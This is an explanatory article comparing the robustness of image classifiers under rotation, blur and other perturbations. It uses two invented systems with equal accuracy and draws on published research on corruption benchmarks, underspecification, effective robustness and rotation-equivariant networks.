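# Equal accuracy, different robustness: comparing the generality of AI systems under rotation, blur and other perturbations

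## Two systems with the same accuracy, and what a perturbation is

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "cat" or "bus". Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly. Pictures in everyday use are often worse than test pictures, because cameras tilt and lenses slip out of focus. Researchers measure robustness by how much of a classifier's performance remains after such changes. Two classifiers with equal accuracy can respond very differently to the same change, and people disagree about whether either one should then be called more general.

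Two fictitious classifiers, A and B, are each right on 80% of the same test photographs of everyday things. All their numbers are invented too. Someone rotates every photograph by 15 degrees and runs both classifiers again, then repeats this at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. They then do the same with blur, applying it to the upright originals in four steps.

| Severity level | Rotation | A, % right | B, % right | Gaussian blur | A, % right | B, % right |
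|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 80 | 80 | 0 pixels | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 15° | 78 | 70 | 1 pixel | 66 | 76 |
| 2 | 30° | 76 | 60 | 2 pixels | 54 | 72 |
| 3 | 45° | 74 | 50 | 3 pixels | 44 | 68 |
| 4 | 60° | 72 | 40 | 4 pixels | 36 | 64 |

Over levels 1 to 4, A averages 75% under rotation and 50% under blur, while B averages 55% and 70%. The mean over all eight altered conditions is (75 + 50)/2 = 62.5% for A and (55 + 70)/2 = 62.5% for B, so they tie on the altered photographs as well as on the untouched ones. But A would suit a camera on a rolling boat better, because the rolling tilts the image and A is more accurate under rotation.

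### The terms in the table

A test set is a collection of labelled pictures that the developer keeps away from the system until the end. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) explain in *Beyond generalization* that the developer usually splits the labelled data at random into training data to fit the model, validation data to help choose its settings, and test data to estimate its error on new cases. That estimate holds for new cases that resemble the old ones. Freiesleben and Grote mention a system for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that matched certified ophthalmologists during development. In a 2020 field study in Thailand, it could not grade many images because clinics had taken them in poor light.

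Clean accuracy is accuracy on the unaltered test pictures, shown as level 0 in the table. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) writes it as P(f(x) = y), the probability that the classifier f gives the right label y to a picture x from the test distribution.

A perturbation is a change to an input that should not change the right answer. For example, a photo of a cat rotated by 30 degrees still shows a cat. A dimension is one kind of perturbation that can vary in strength, and its severity is that strength. For rotation, severity is the angle in degrees. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, with weights that fall off in a bell curve. Its severity is the width of that curve in pixels, and a wider curve removes coarser detail.

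*Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) uses dimensions to evaluate artificial systems of very different kinds. Each dimension must come in degrees and be distinct enough from the others to deserve its own assessment. The word has a similar meaning here, rather than that of a coordinate in a mathematical space. The paper also borrows from psychophysics a contrast between separable dimensions, like colour and shape, and integral ones, like hue and saturation, which always occur together. Rotation and blur are separable as operations on a photograph, because you can apply either without the other.

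How finely to divide the dimensions is partly a matter of choice. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, a test that applies 15 kinds of damage at five severity levels to photographs from the ImageNet collection, for 75 conditions in all. Four of the 15 are blurs (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), and a table with a single blur column leaves out any differences between them.

An intra-dimensional comparison is between two systems on one dimension, such as A's 72% and B's 40% at 60 degrees of rotation. An inter-dimensional comparison is between performance on one dimension and performance on another, such as weighing A's 32-point lead at 60 degrees against B's 28-point lead at a blur of 4 pixels.

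### Common perturbations, adversarial ones, and changes of task

The person who rotated the photographs by 30 degrees chose that angle without checking how it would affect A or B, so the rotation is a common perturbation. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) describes common corruptions as changes to an image's appearance that preserve its semantic content and are not crafted to fool a network. To make an adversarial perturbation, an attacker searches for a change, typically too small for a person to notice, that makes a particular classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe corruption robustness as average performance over a set of changes chosen without regard to the classifier, and adversarial robustness as performance under the worst small change tailored to it.

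The same dimension can be used for both kinds of test. Suppose an attacker can choose, for each photograph, whichever of the five angles in the table makes B fail. B then scores only on photographs it gets right at every angle, so its accuracy is at most 40%, its lowest in the table. It could be far lower if different photographs fail at different angles. A's accuracy is at most 72%. The table alone doesn't determine either system's exact accuracy under this attack.

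A system that does well on one kind of test may do poorly on the other. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier work proving that neural networks can be robust to random noise but still vulnerable to adversarial attacks. All the numbers for A and B come from common perturbations, so they don't measure robustness to attacks.

Changing the task is different from perturbing the pictures. If the question becomes "which breed of cat is this?", the pictures stay the same but the right answers change, so a lower score doesn't measure robustness. Whether rotation is a perturbation also depends on the task. If the task is to report how far the camera was tilted, turning the photograph by 60 degrees changes the right answer by 60 degrees, and a system that kept giving the same answer would be wrong. A test with more buses and fewer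 cats has what Freiesleben and Grote call a label shift, in which the mix of answers changes even if nobody has altered a picture.

### What "robust" means

Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, summarised 380 papers and concluded that robustness is ill-defined. Under the general definition they report, a model is robust if its performance is insensitive to miscalculations of its parameters, the numbers inside the model. That property is reasonable to want, but the definition doesn't cover rotating a photograph, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

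A more usable definition comes from the study of networks such as power grids and food webs. *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks* (Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adapts a proposal by David Alderson and John Doyle and defines robustness as the insensitivity of a property of a system, or of a model of it, to a set of perturbations. The paper gives "Are bacteria robust?" as an example of a question that has no answer until one specifies which bacteria in which environment, which property (growth, say, or movement), which disturbances (heat, pressure, lack of nutrients), and how to measure insensitivity. Leaving these open produces apparent contradictions. For example, one study the paper cites found that food webs with denser connections better withstood the loss of species, while another found the opposite for networks of mutually beneficial species. Both can be right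 because they looked at different systems.

The question "Is A robust?" has the same defect. Freiesleben and Grote repair it by specifying a target (what should stay stable), a modifier (what changes), a domain (which changes count) and a tolerance (how much the target may move). The target is robust if no change in the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. If the target is accuracy and the tolerance is 10 percentage points, A is robust to rotation up to 60 degrees, the whole range tested, because it loses only 8 points there. It is not robust to even the mildest blur, where it loses 14. B is robust to rotation up to 15 degrees and to blur up to 2 pixels. Raising the tolerance to 16 points would make B count as robust to blur over the whole range, although B itself would not have changed. The right tolerance depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would set it lower for a system that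 supports clinical decisions than for one that filters out e-mails from fraudulent academic publishers.

The choice of what to preserve matters just as much. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) separates two requirements. Correctness-preservation requires that accuracy not fall after the change. Prediction-preservation requires that the classifier give the same label as before, right or wrong. A program that answers "cat" to every picture satisfies the second requirement perfectly but is useless. Conversely, a small fall in accuracy can hide many changed answers. The 8-point fall in system A's accuracy between 0 and 60 degrees could mean that 8% of the photographs went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, or that 20% went wrong while 12% came right.

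*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* objects that current evaluations rely mostly on task metrics such as accuracy, a practice it says lacks a theoretical justification. The objection has some force, because a net figure can conceal a lot. Accuracy is still the natural target for A and B, because they tie on it. Since both start at 80%, the system that loses fewer points in a given condition always has the higher accuracy there, which simplifies the comparison.

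### Where a perturbation changes the right answer

All of this assumes that a perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged, but past some severity it doesn't. The standard example is a handwritten 6, which becomes a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees. *A survey on Image Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* (Shorten and Khoshgoftaar, 2019) discusses this example in connection with training, where developers add altered copies of pictures to the data. It calls an alteration "safe" if it is likely to preserve the label, and judges rotation generally safe for telling cats from dogs but unsafe for telling 6 from 9. It also makes the stronger claim that every image operation changes the label at some magnitude. This seems too strong for rotating a cat, since no angle makes it a dog. For blur it is surely right, at least in the sense that a picture blurred enough no longer gives any basis for the label.

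*Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) calls a classification invariant under a collection of transformations G if φ(gx) = φ(x) for every picture x and every g in G, where φ gives the true label. The paper notes that digit recognition is invariant under rotation only to certain degrees. Suppose a turn of 15 degrees never changed the true label of any picture. Then twelve such turns, which add up to 180 degrees, would not change it either, and a 6 would be a 9. Some 15-degree turns must therefore change the true label, even though 15 degrees is harmless to an upright 6. The limit depends on the picture's starting orientation as well as the size of the turn, so a test that allows rotations of "at most 15 degrees" assumes that the pictures start roughly upright.

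Blur also has a limit, but for a different reason than rotation. An upside-down photograph still shows the cat and can be turned back, whereas heavy blur removes detail until the picture could just as well show a dog. If the correct label remains "cat" because a cat was in front of the camera, every classifier's accuracy falls towards the level of guessing, which is 10% with ten equally common labels, and the test no longer distinguishes between classifiers. Shorten and Khoshgoftaar suggest that a better label for an ambiguous picture might be half one class and half the other, though they note that working out such labels takes considerable resources.

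To set the limit, Hu and colleagues propose that a vision system should keep performing well as long as an alteration stays within the range where human performance does not suffer. They estimated that range for eight alterations, including defocus blur, from the answers of about 2,000 participants who had to recognise cars in altered pictures. They measure an alteration by how much it degrades the visible picture, with 0 meaning no perceptible harm, rather than by the software setting, because the same brightening can improve a dark photograph and degrade a pale one. For artificial frost, the limit was 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for keeping the same prediction. Rotation was not one of the eight, and the scale suits changes that behave locally like fading plus noise, which describes blur much better than rotation.

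It is reasonable to require a system to recognise at least the perturbed images that people can, but an image may still contain enough information to identify it when people no longer can. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) reports an experiment in which a network was trained on handwritten digits rotated by 90 and 270 degrees, then tested on upright and upside-down ones. Consistency between the two fell by only 2 to 3% for 6 and 9, less than expected. The paper tentatively suggests that the network had learned features that people find harder to detect, in which case an upside-down 6 can sometimes be told apart from a 9.

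Even a small change can alter the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a procedure that starts from an image of an 8, finds a similar 3 in the training data, and copies over just enough of the difference to make people read a 3. The change counts as successful if more than 70% of a panel agree on the new label. A classifier that still answered "8" would be wrong because it was too stable. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls this failure excessive invariance and treats it as the complement of the more familiar excessive sensitivity, in which the output changes when it shouldn't. According to *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (2021), many popular definitions of robustness miss excessive invariance because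 they measure only how large a change it takes to alter the classification.

Scores that hold steady as severity rises are therefore a good sign only up to the limit. If a test turned handwritten digits upside down but kept the original labels, it would mark a classifier correct for calling an upside-down 6 a 6, even though it is now a 9. Rotation doesn't cause this problem for the photographs used to test A and B, because a bus rotated by 60 degrees is still a bus. For blur, the photographs have to be large enough for a person to name what is in them at every level in the table, since a blur width of 4 pixels is mild on a photograph several hundred pixels across but makes a 32-pixel thumbnail unrecognizable. Otherwise, A's fall from 80% to 36% might be partly due to the size of the photographs.

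## What equal accuracy leaves undetermined

A and B both score 80%, so they get the same number of test photographs wrong, but not necessarily the same ones. On a test set of 1,000, each makes 200 errors. These could all fall on the same 200 photographs, or on 400 different ones, in which case exactly one system is right on 40% of the set. In general, if both are wrong on a share s of the photographs, exactly one is right on 2 × (20% − s). The overlap matters to anyone who could use both systems. Someone who always knew which one to trust would get every photograph right if the errors never overlapped, but only 80% if they always did.

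Independent errors would coincide on 20% × 20% = 4% of the photographs. The errors of real networks can overlap far more. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the network's starting weights. On average, a copy mislabelled 24.1% of the clean test pictures, and two copies gave different labels to 16% of them. Two copies must give different labels to any picture that only one of them gets wrong, so such pictures make up at most 16% of the total, or an average of 8% per copy. A typical pair must therefore have been wrong together on at least 24.1 − 8 = 16.1% of the pictures, compared with 5.8% if their errors were independent.

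Two systems could give identical answers on all 1,000 photographs and still differ on rotated ones. For example, a program could store the test photographs with A's answers and reply "cat" to anything else. It would match A on the test set, including A's errors, but would answer "cat" for every rotated photograph of a bus.

### When a tie is only statistical

A system's score on a sample of photographs estimates its accuracy on all photographs of that sort. With true accuracy p and n photographs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. At 80% accuracy, that distance is 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 photographs and 0.8 for 10,000. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 615,000 photographs.

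Checking whether two such intervals overlap is a poor way to compare systems on a shared test set, because it ignores which photographs each system got right. Suppose a third classifier, C, scores 78% on the same 1,000 photographs on which A scores 80%. A could lead by 20 photographs because A alone is right on 25 and C alone on 5, or because A alone is right on 180 and C alone on 160. The 25–5 split is much harder to attribute to chance.

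McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the photographs on which one system is right and the other wrong. If the two systems are equally accurate, either one is equally likely to be right on each of these photographs. If only the first system is right on b photographs and only the second on c, the statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), which exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time when the true accuracies are equal. The 25–5 split gives 13.3 and the 180–160 split gives 1.2. A test that treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of photographs would give about 1.2 for both splits, missing the evidence of a difference in the 25–5 split.

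For A and B, b equals c and the statistic is zero however much their errors overlap, but this doesn't show that their true accuracies are equal. If only A is right on 10 of the 1,000 photographs and only B is right on another 10, the 95% interval for the true difference extends about 0.9 points either way, compared with 3.9 points if their errors never coincide. The margin can't exceed 6.2 points on 1,000 photographs, whatever the overlap, so the smallest gap between A and B on the altered photographs, 8 points at 15 degrees of rotation, is too large to attribute to sampling error. Adding more angles wouldn't improve the precision much, because five versions of each photograph would still show only 1,000 separate scenes.

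### Training can return any of several tied systems

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with about equally low test error. The procedure doesn't favour predictors that also stay accurate under blur, so chance partly determines whether the developer gets one.

They illustrate this with a model of an epidemic with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with a period of 10 days and a rate of 0.7 a day with a period of 2 days both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But by the model's equations, infections peak at about 30% of the population with the longer period and at under 5% with the shorter one.

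Underspecification makes identically trained copies of a system fail to different degrees. This differs from the more familiar problem of a network learning a misleading cue. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Because the ink helps on test data, one would expect every copy of such a system to pick up the same defect.

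To look for it, they tested the 50 ResNet-50 copies on ImageNet-C at its highest severity, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings and positions. They also ran both tests on 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million pictures. The BiT copies differed only in the random choices made in the final stage of training. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

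| Test pictures | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On clean pictures, the copies of each network differed in accuracy about as much as they would if errors fell among them at random. Under pixelation, the ResNet-50 copies varied over twenty times as much. Picking the copy with the best clean score would not have helped find a robust one, because clean accuracy correlated only weakly with accuracy under each corruption, and the 95% intervals for these correlations all included zero.

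The experiment shows that equally accurate models can differ in robustness, but the differences due to the seed are small compared with the accuracy that every copy lost. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4 between copies. For motion blur the standard deviation was 0.7, while A and B are 28 points apart at the strongest blur in their table. If A and B were real systems, a different seed would be an unlikely explanation for that gap, and a difference in training data or design would be much more plausible.

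### Clean accuracy often predicts shifted accuracy

Across a wide range of systems, clean accuracy was an excellent guide to accuracy on altered pictures, which one would not expect if training left behaviour on those pictures undetermined. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 systems, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to deep networks. They measured each system's accuracy on test data like its training data and again on shifted data, meaning data from a different source or with some alteration, and plotted one accuracy against the other on axes stretched near 0% and 100%.

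The results often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. For systems trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, R² was 0.990 under artificial fog and 0.940 under changed brightness. The fit was also close for other corruptions, including defocus blur. For ImageNet systems tested on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected by closely following the original procedure, R² was 0.996. Training for longer, adding more data of the same kind or changing a network's settings moved systems along the line.

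Two systems with equal clean accuracy are at the same point on such a line, so we would expect them to be about equally accurate in fog. The line is compatible with the seed experiment because the systems that Miller and colleagues compared ranged from weak to very accurate, whereas the clean scores of the ResNet-50 copies barely varied. Suppose accuracy under some corruption has a standard deviation of 20 points across a varied collection of systems, and individual systems deviate from the line with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. R² is then 1 − (2.4/20)², or about 0.99, and the line fits almost perfectly. Among systems with equal clean accuracy, though, the line explains none of the variation, which consists entirely of these deviations.

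Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model of why the line appears. Two classes form round clouds of points on opposite sides of the origin, in a space with many coordinates. The shift multiplies the distance of the centres from the origin by α, widens the clouds by a factor γ, and adds a push in a random direction. For a linear classifier with accuracy acc before the shift and acc′ after it,

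Φ⁻¹(acc′) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(acc),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, every linear classifier at 80% would fall to about 72%. The approximation improves as the number of coordinates grows, because a random push is then unlikely to line up with the direction on which a particular classifier relies. An attacker who knows the classifier can aim the push and take it well off the line. In a similar theoretical setting, D'Amour and colleagues found that a small shift aimed at one predictor tripled its error and left an equally accurate one almost unaffected.

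The shape of the clouds matters too. If the data vary much more in some directions than in others, noise of equal strength in every direction does most harm to classifiers that rely on directions in which the data hardly vary. Two classifiers can therefore be equally accurate on clean data but differ in accuracy under noise. On CIFAR-10, noise of equal strength in every direction gave an R² of only 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise with the same pattern of variation as the photographs.

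Miller and colleagues found a much wider scatter on Camelyon17, a set of breast tissue images used to test tumour detection. Systems that scored 95% on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 95% on images from a new one. Averaging each system over ten training runs hardly changed the fit between the two accuracies, so chance differences between runs were not enough to explain the scatter. Varying the colours of the training images to imitate staining differences between hospitals raised R² from 0.40 to 0.77. Systems with equal accuracy on familiar hospitals can therefore differ by 45 points on real data from a new one, a larger gap than A and B ever show.

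### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned the line into a baseline. They give the example of a system that falls from 80% to 75% on shifted data and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The system that started at 90% is still ahead, but only because it began so much higher. They define effective robustness as

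ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is clean accuracy, acc₂ is shifted accuracy, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy one would expect of an ordinary system with that clean accuracy. To estimate β, they fitted a line to 78 ImageNet networks whose developers had made no special effort at robustness.

Suppose ordinary systems at 80% clean accuracy averaged 60% on photographs rotated by 60 degrees. A would then have an effective robustness of 72 − 60 = +12 points and B of 40 − 60 = −20. A would lead by 32 points whatever figure replaced the invented 60%, because the same baseline is subtracted from both scores. Effective robustness therefore always ranks systems with equal clean accuracy in the same order as plain accuracy on the shifted pictures, and the correction matters only when clean scores differ.

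Effective robustness, the difference between a network's actual and predicted accuracy on shifted data, varies a lot with the shift. It was small on ImageNetV2. Among the more accurate of the 204 networks that Taori and colleagues tested, the notable exceptions had effective robustness of 1 to 2 points, and their developers had used much more training data. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renderings, effective robustness reached 29 points. However, high effective robustness is not always worth having. On one test using neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but they were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same networks without such training.

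### Whether the relation still holds

More recent work supports the relation for some shifts and not for others. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested image classifiers on nuisance changes of gradually increasing strength, and clean and shifted accuracy were again correlated. Larger networks lost less accuracy, but within DeiT3, a family of networks of different sizes, the partial correlation between size and shifted accuracy, controlling for clean accuracy, was −0.358. The larger networks did better on shifted pictures because they were more accurate to begin with. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes the same kind of correction for language models, removing the effect of performance on familiar data before comparing results across shifted test sets.

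Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that the relation between clean and shifted accuracy can reverse. If the training data are noisy and contain many features irrelevant to the task, systems with higher clean accuracy can have lower shifted accuracy. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports a weaker failure of the relation. It studies data from several sources in which the mix of labels in each source changes, and scores a system by its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Across five training runs with different seeds, that score on familiar data didn't correlate strongly with the score on shifted data. Five near-identical systems are weak evidence about a trend across thousands of varied ones, but they are the right comparison for someone choosing between systems with equal accuracy.

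Disagreement between systems is another clue, and it can be measured without knowing the right answers. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) cites earlier work in which the disagreement between two networks trained with different seeds closely tracked their error on familiar data. This held if the networks were well calibrated as a group, meaning their confidence matched how often they were right. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that agreement also predicted accuracy on shifted pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.926 on ImageNet-R, even though calibration was poor there. If A and B disagreed much more on a boat than on the test set, the crew would have a warning but wouldn't know which of the two was wrong.

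### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Two systems that are equally accurate on clean pictures and under every perturbation can still make different mistakes. Given 100 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, one classifier might call 20 cats dogs and 20 dogs cats, while another calls 40 cats dogs and gets every dog right. Both are 80% accurate, but someone using them to count cats would get 100 from the first and 60 from the second.

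Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, compared such imbalances in people and networks. They used about 83,000 human responses to pictures in 16 classes, under 12 kinds of perturbation including rotation, and networks' responses to the same kinds of picture. For each pair of classes, they compared how often the first was mistaken for the second with how often the reverse happened. They call the share of pairs with any imbalance its breadth, and the average size of the imbalance in those pairs its strength. People's imbalances had greater breadth (0.712, against 0.535 for the networks), but the networks' were over three times as strong (0.141, against 0.042 for people).

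Accuracy doesn't seem to explain the contrast. Three standard networks had more lopsided errors than people overall without differing significantly from them in accuracy. The human data were much sparser than the network data, however, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove equal accuracy. Training on distorted pictures could reduce the networks' strength to 0.030 or below, which is below the human figure, but their breadth stayed well below the human level. Strength is probably the safer measure. Breadth includes even the slightest imbalance, so it depends on the number of responses, and individual people scored lower on it than the pooled group did.

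Caglar and colleagues also asked whether the arrangement of errors affects how well a system preserves distinctions between classes as it tolerates more error. In simulations that controlled for accuracy, systems preserved these distinctions better when imbalances were spread thinly over many pairs of classes, and worse when they were concentrated on a few classes. In the responses of people and networks, most of the association disappeared when the researchers controlled for accuracy, so the evidence for an effect beyond accuracy comes mainly from the simulations.

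## Why systems differ when images are rotated

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides filters, which are small grids of numbers, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. Because the filter is the same everywhere, a pattern gives the same result wherever it appears in the image, but rotating the pattern usually changes the result.

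### A filter for vertical edges

A 3 by 3 filter with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right outputs the sum of the three pixels on the right minus the sum of the three on the left. In a 6 by 6 pixel image with a black left half (0) and a white right half (1), every row is 0 0 0 1 1 1. The filter fits into four positions along a row and outputs 0 3 3 0, where the 3s mark the edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the output also moves one pixel to the right and becomes 0 0 3 3.

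Turning the original picture 90 degrees clockwise makes the top half black and the bottom half white. All the pixels in a row are then equal, so left and right cancel and the output is 0 everywhere. If the output had turned with the picture, it would contain a horizontal band of 3s. At 45 degrees the highest output is 2. At 180 degrees the edge gives −3, which many networks replace with 0 before the next layer.

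Cohen and Welling (2016) derive the general rule in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*. If f is the picture and ψ the filter, the output at position x is

Σ_y f(y) ψ(y − x).

Shifting the picture by t replaces f(y) with f(y − t). Renaming the summation variable then gives Σ_y f(y) ψ(y − (x − t)), which is the old output at x − t. For rotation, let R turn a picture or filter, let R⁻¹ turn it back, and let ⋆ stand for the filtering. Then

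R(f) ⋆ ψ = R(f ⋆ R⁻¹(ψ)).

Filtering the turned picture is therefore like filtering the original with the filter turned the opposite way. In the example, the turned filter detects horizontal edges, and the upright picture has none. *HexaConv* (2018) adds that the new output can't be expressed in terms of the old one. It also notes that even the rule for shifts is exact only on an infinite plane, and real pictures have borders.

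Convolution is equivariant to shifts but not to rotations. Cohen and Welling define equivariance as Φ(Tx) = T′Φ(x), where Φ is the network or layer, T transforms the input and T′ makes the corresponding change to the output. Invariance is the special case in which T′ changes nothing. The final label should be invariant, but inner layers need equivariance, because later layers can't compute whether a car's wheels are below its windows if earlier layers have discarded their positions.

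An ordinary network can still learn to cope with rotation. Cohen and Welling point out that if it learns turned copies of the same filter, their combined outputs are equivariant. Upright photographs contain edges at many angles, so the early filters probably come in several orientations. Later filters combine parts, and upright photographs rarely show those parts in turned arrangements, such as a car's wheels above its windows. If A had learned many more turned combinations than B, that would explain A's lead under rotation. The same reasoning applies to vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compare them. They have no built-in equivariance either, as Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*.

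### How much a small rotation can cost

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested standard convolutional networks on three image datasets. They combined 31 rotations of up to 30 degrees with five shifts along each axis of up to about 10% of the image's width, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all 775 combinations.

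| Test pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 31% |

These results are adversarial and include shifts as well as rotations. A single random combination of the two, which is closer to the tests of A and B, lowered accuracy much less, though still by up to 30%.

Attackers who alter individual pixels usually choose their changes by following the slope of the network's error upward. Engstrom and colleagues found that this worked poorly for rotations and shifts because the error has many separate peaks. A network could therefore be right about a photograph at 15 and 30 degrees but wrong at 22, and a test at four angles would miss that mistake. They also found that training a network to resist pixel attacks didn't make it robust to rotations and shifts.

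### Ways to make a network robust

The simplest remedy is to rotate the training images at random. Engstrom and colleagues found that training with random rotations and shifts largely solved the problem for handwritten digits. On ImageNet it raised worst-case accuracy only from 31% to 34%, and on some data it lowered accuracy on unaltered images. They also generated ten random versions of each training image and trained on the one the network classified worst, which took about six times as long as ordinary training.

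Cohen and Welling instead build the rotations into the network. Each filter comes in four copies, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. At the upright edge in the example, the four copies give 3, 0, −3 and 0. After a quarter turn clockwise they give 0, 3, 0 and −3, the same numbers shifted by one place. The largest is still 3, so a later layer that keeps only the largest is invariant to quarter turns. Their networks made 2.28% errors on a set of rotated digits, the best result published at the time. They describe the extra computation as negligible, although each filter produces four maps of outputs instead of one. The invariance is guaranteed only for multiples of 90 degrees, so the guarantee would not apply to any of the angles at which A and B differ.

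Another approach is to estimate how far the picture has been turned, turn it back, and then classify it. If the estimate were always within 15 degrees, B would score roughly 70% or more on photographs rotated by 60 degrees, instead of 40%. But mistakes in the estimate can cause mistakes in classification. If the estimator wrongly turned 5% of upright photographs by 60 degrees, B's clean accuracy would fall from 80% to about 78%. Some pictures, such as a table seen from above, also have no obvious upright position.

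The last approach requires no change to training. The network classifies several rotated copies of each new photograph, and the most common label is used. Engstrom and colleagues used copies randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%. Classifying ten copies takes about ten times as long as classifying one. Voting helps only if the network makes different mistakes on different copies. If a photograph is already tilted by 30 degrees, B would classify copies tilted by between 15 and 45 degrees. Its accuracy falls from 70% to 50% over that range, so voting might do better or worse than the 60% B gets without it. Voting over all four quarter turns gives exact invariance to quarter turns, because rotating the photograph by 90 degrees only changes the order of the same four copies. But if the network recognises only the upright copy, the most common label can be wrong. Engstrom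 and colleagues combined voting with the slower training method and raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet to 56%.

### Why upright test photographs don't reward robustness

People usually hold a camera level, so a standard test set contains few strongly tilted photographs. Suppose 2% of the test photographs were tilted by 60 degrees and the rest were upright. A would score 79.8% and B 79.2%, a gap that most developers would ignore. A developer who chooses by that score has little reason to accept slower training or classification for the sake of robustness, and good reason to reject any method that lowers clean accuracy. Orientation is also useful evidence in upright photographs, where the sky is nearly always at the top, so a classifier that relies on it can gain clean accuracy but lose robustness.

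Equivariant layers are a partial exception. Cohen and Welling found that they reduced errors on CIFAR-10 too, even though its photographs are mostly upright. This is probably because edges and small parts appear at many angles even in upright scenes, so a filter that covers four orientations learns from more examples. If so, the layers improve the test score by learning more efficiently, and some robustness to rotation is a by-product.

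### What else changes when someone rotates a picture

Software that rotates a picture by 30 degrees must work out colours for points that fall between the original pixels. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. A point halfway between a black pixel and a white one becomes grey, so the picture gets slightly blurrier. Averaged over all positions, the blur has a width of √(1/6), or about 0.4 pixels. Rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees moves every pixel exactly onto an original pixel's position, so it causes no blur.

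A rotation test therefore also tests blur a little, which lowers the score of a blur-sensitive system like A. The effect can't be large in the invented numbers, since A loses 14 points at a blur of 1 pixel but only 2 points at 15 degrees of rotation. B loses 4 points at a blur of 1 pixel, so the milder blur from interpolation should account for less than half of the 10 points it loses at 15 degrees. In a real test, the experimenter could check for this effect by rotating photographs 30 degrees and back, then measuring accuracy on the resulting images, which are upright but have been interpolated twice.

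A second problem is that when a square photograph turns inside a fixed square frame, its corners leave the frame and empty triangles appear. The share of the photograph that remains is 2/(1 + sin θ + cos θ), which is 90% at 15 degrees, 85% at 30, 83% at 45 and 85% at 60. The loss is greatest at 45 degrees and disappears at 90, so a dip in accuracy at 45 degrees followed by a recovery might come from the corners rather than the orientation.

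Engstrom and colleagues filled the gaps left by rotation with black, which is harmless for white digits on black but adds strange shapes to a photograph. They also show misclassified examples in which reflected parts of the picture fill the gaps. A cleaner solution is to hide everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame, at every angle including 0. Each version then shows the same content, though this removes about 21% of the picture.

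### Turning the object instead of the picture

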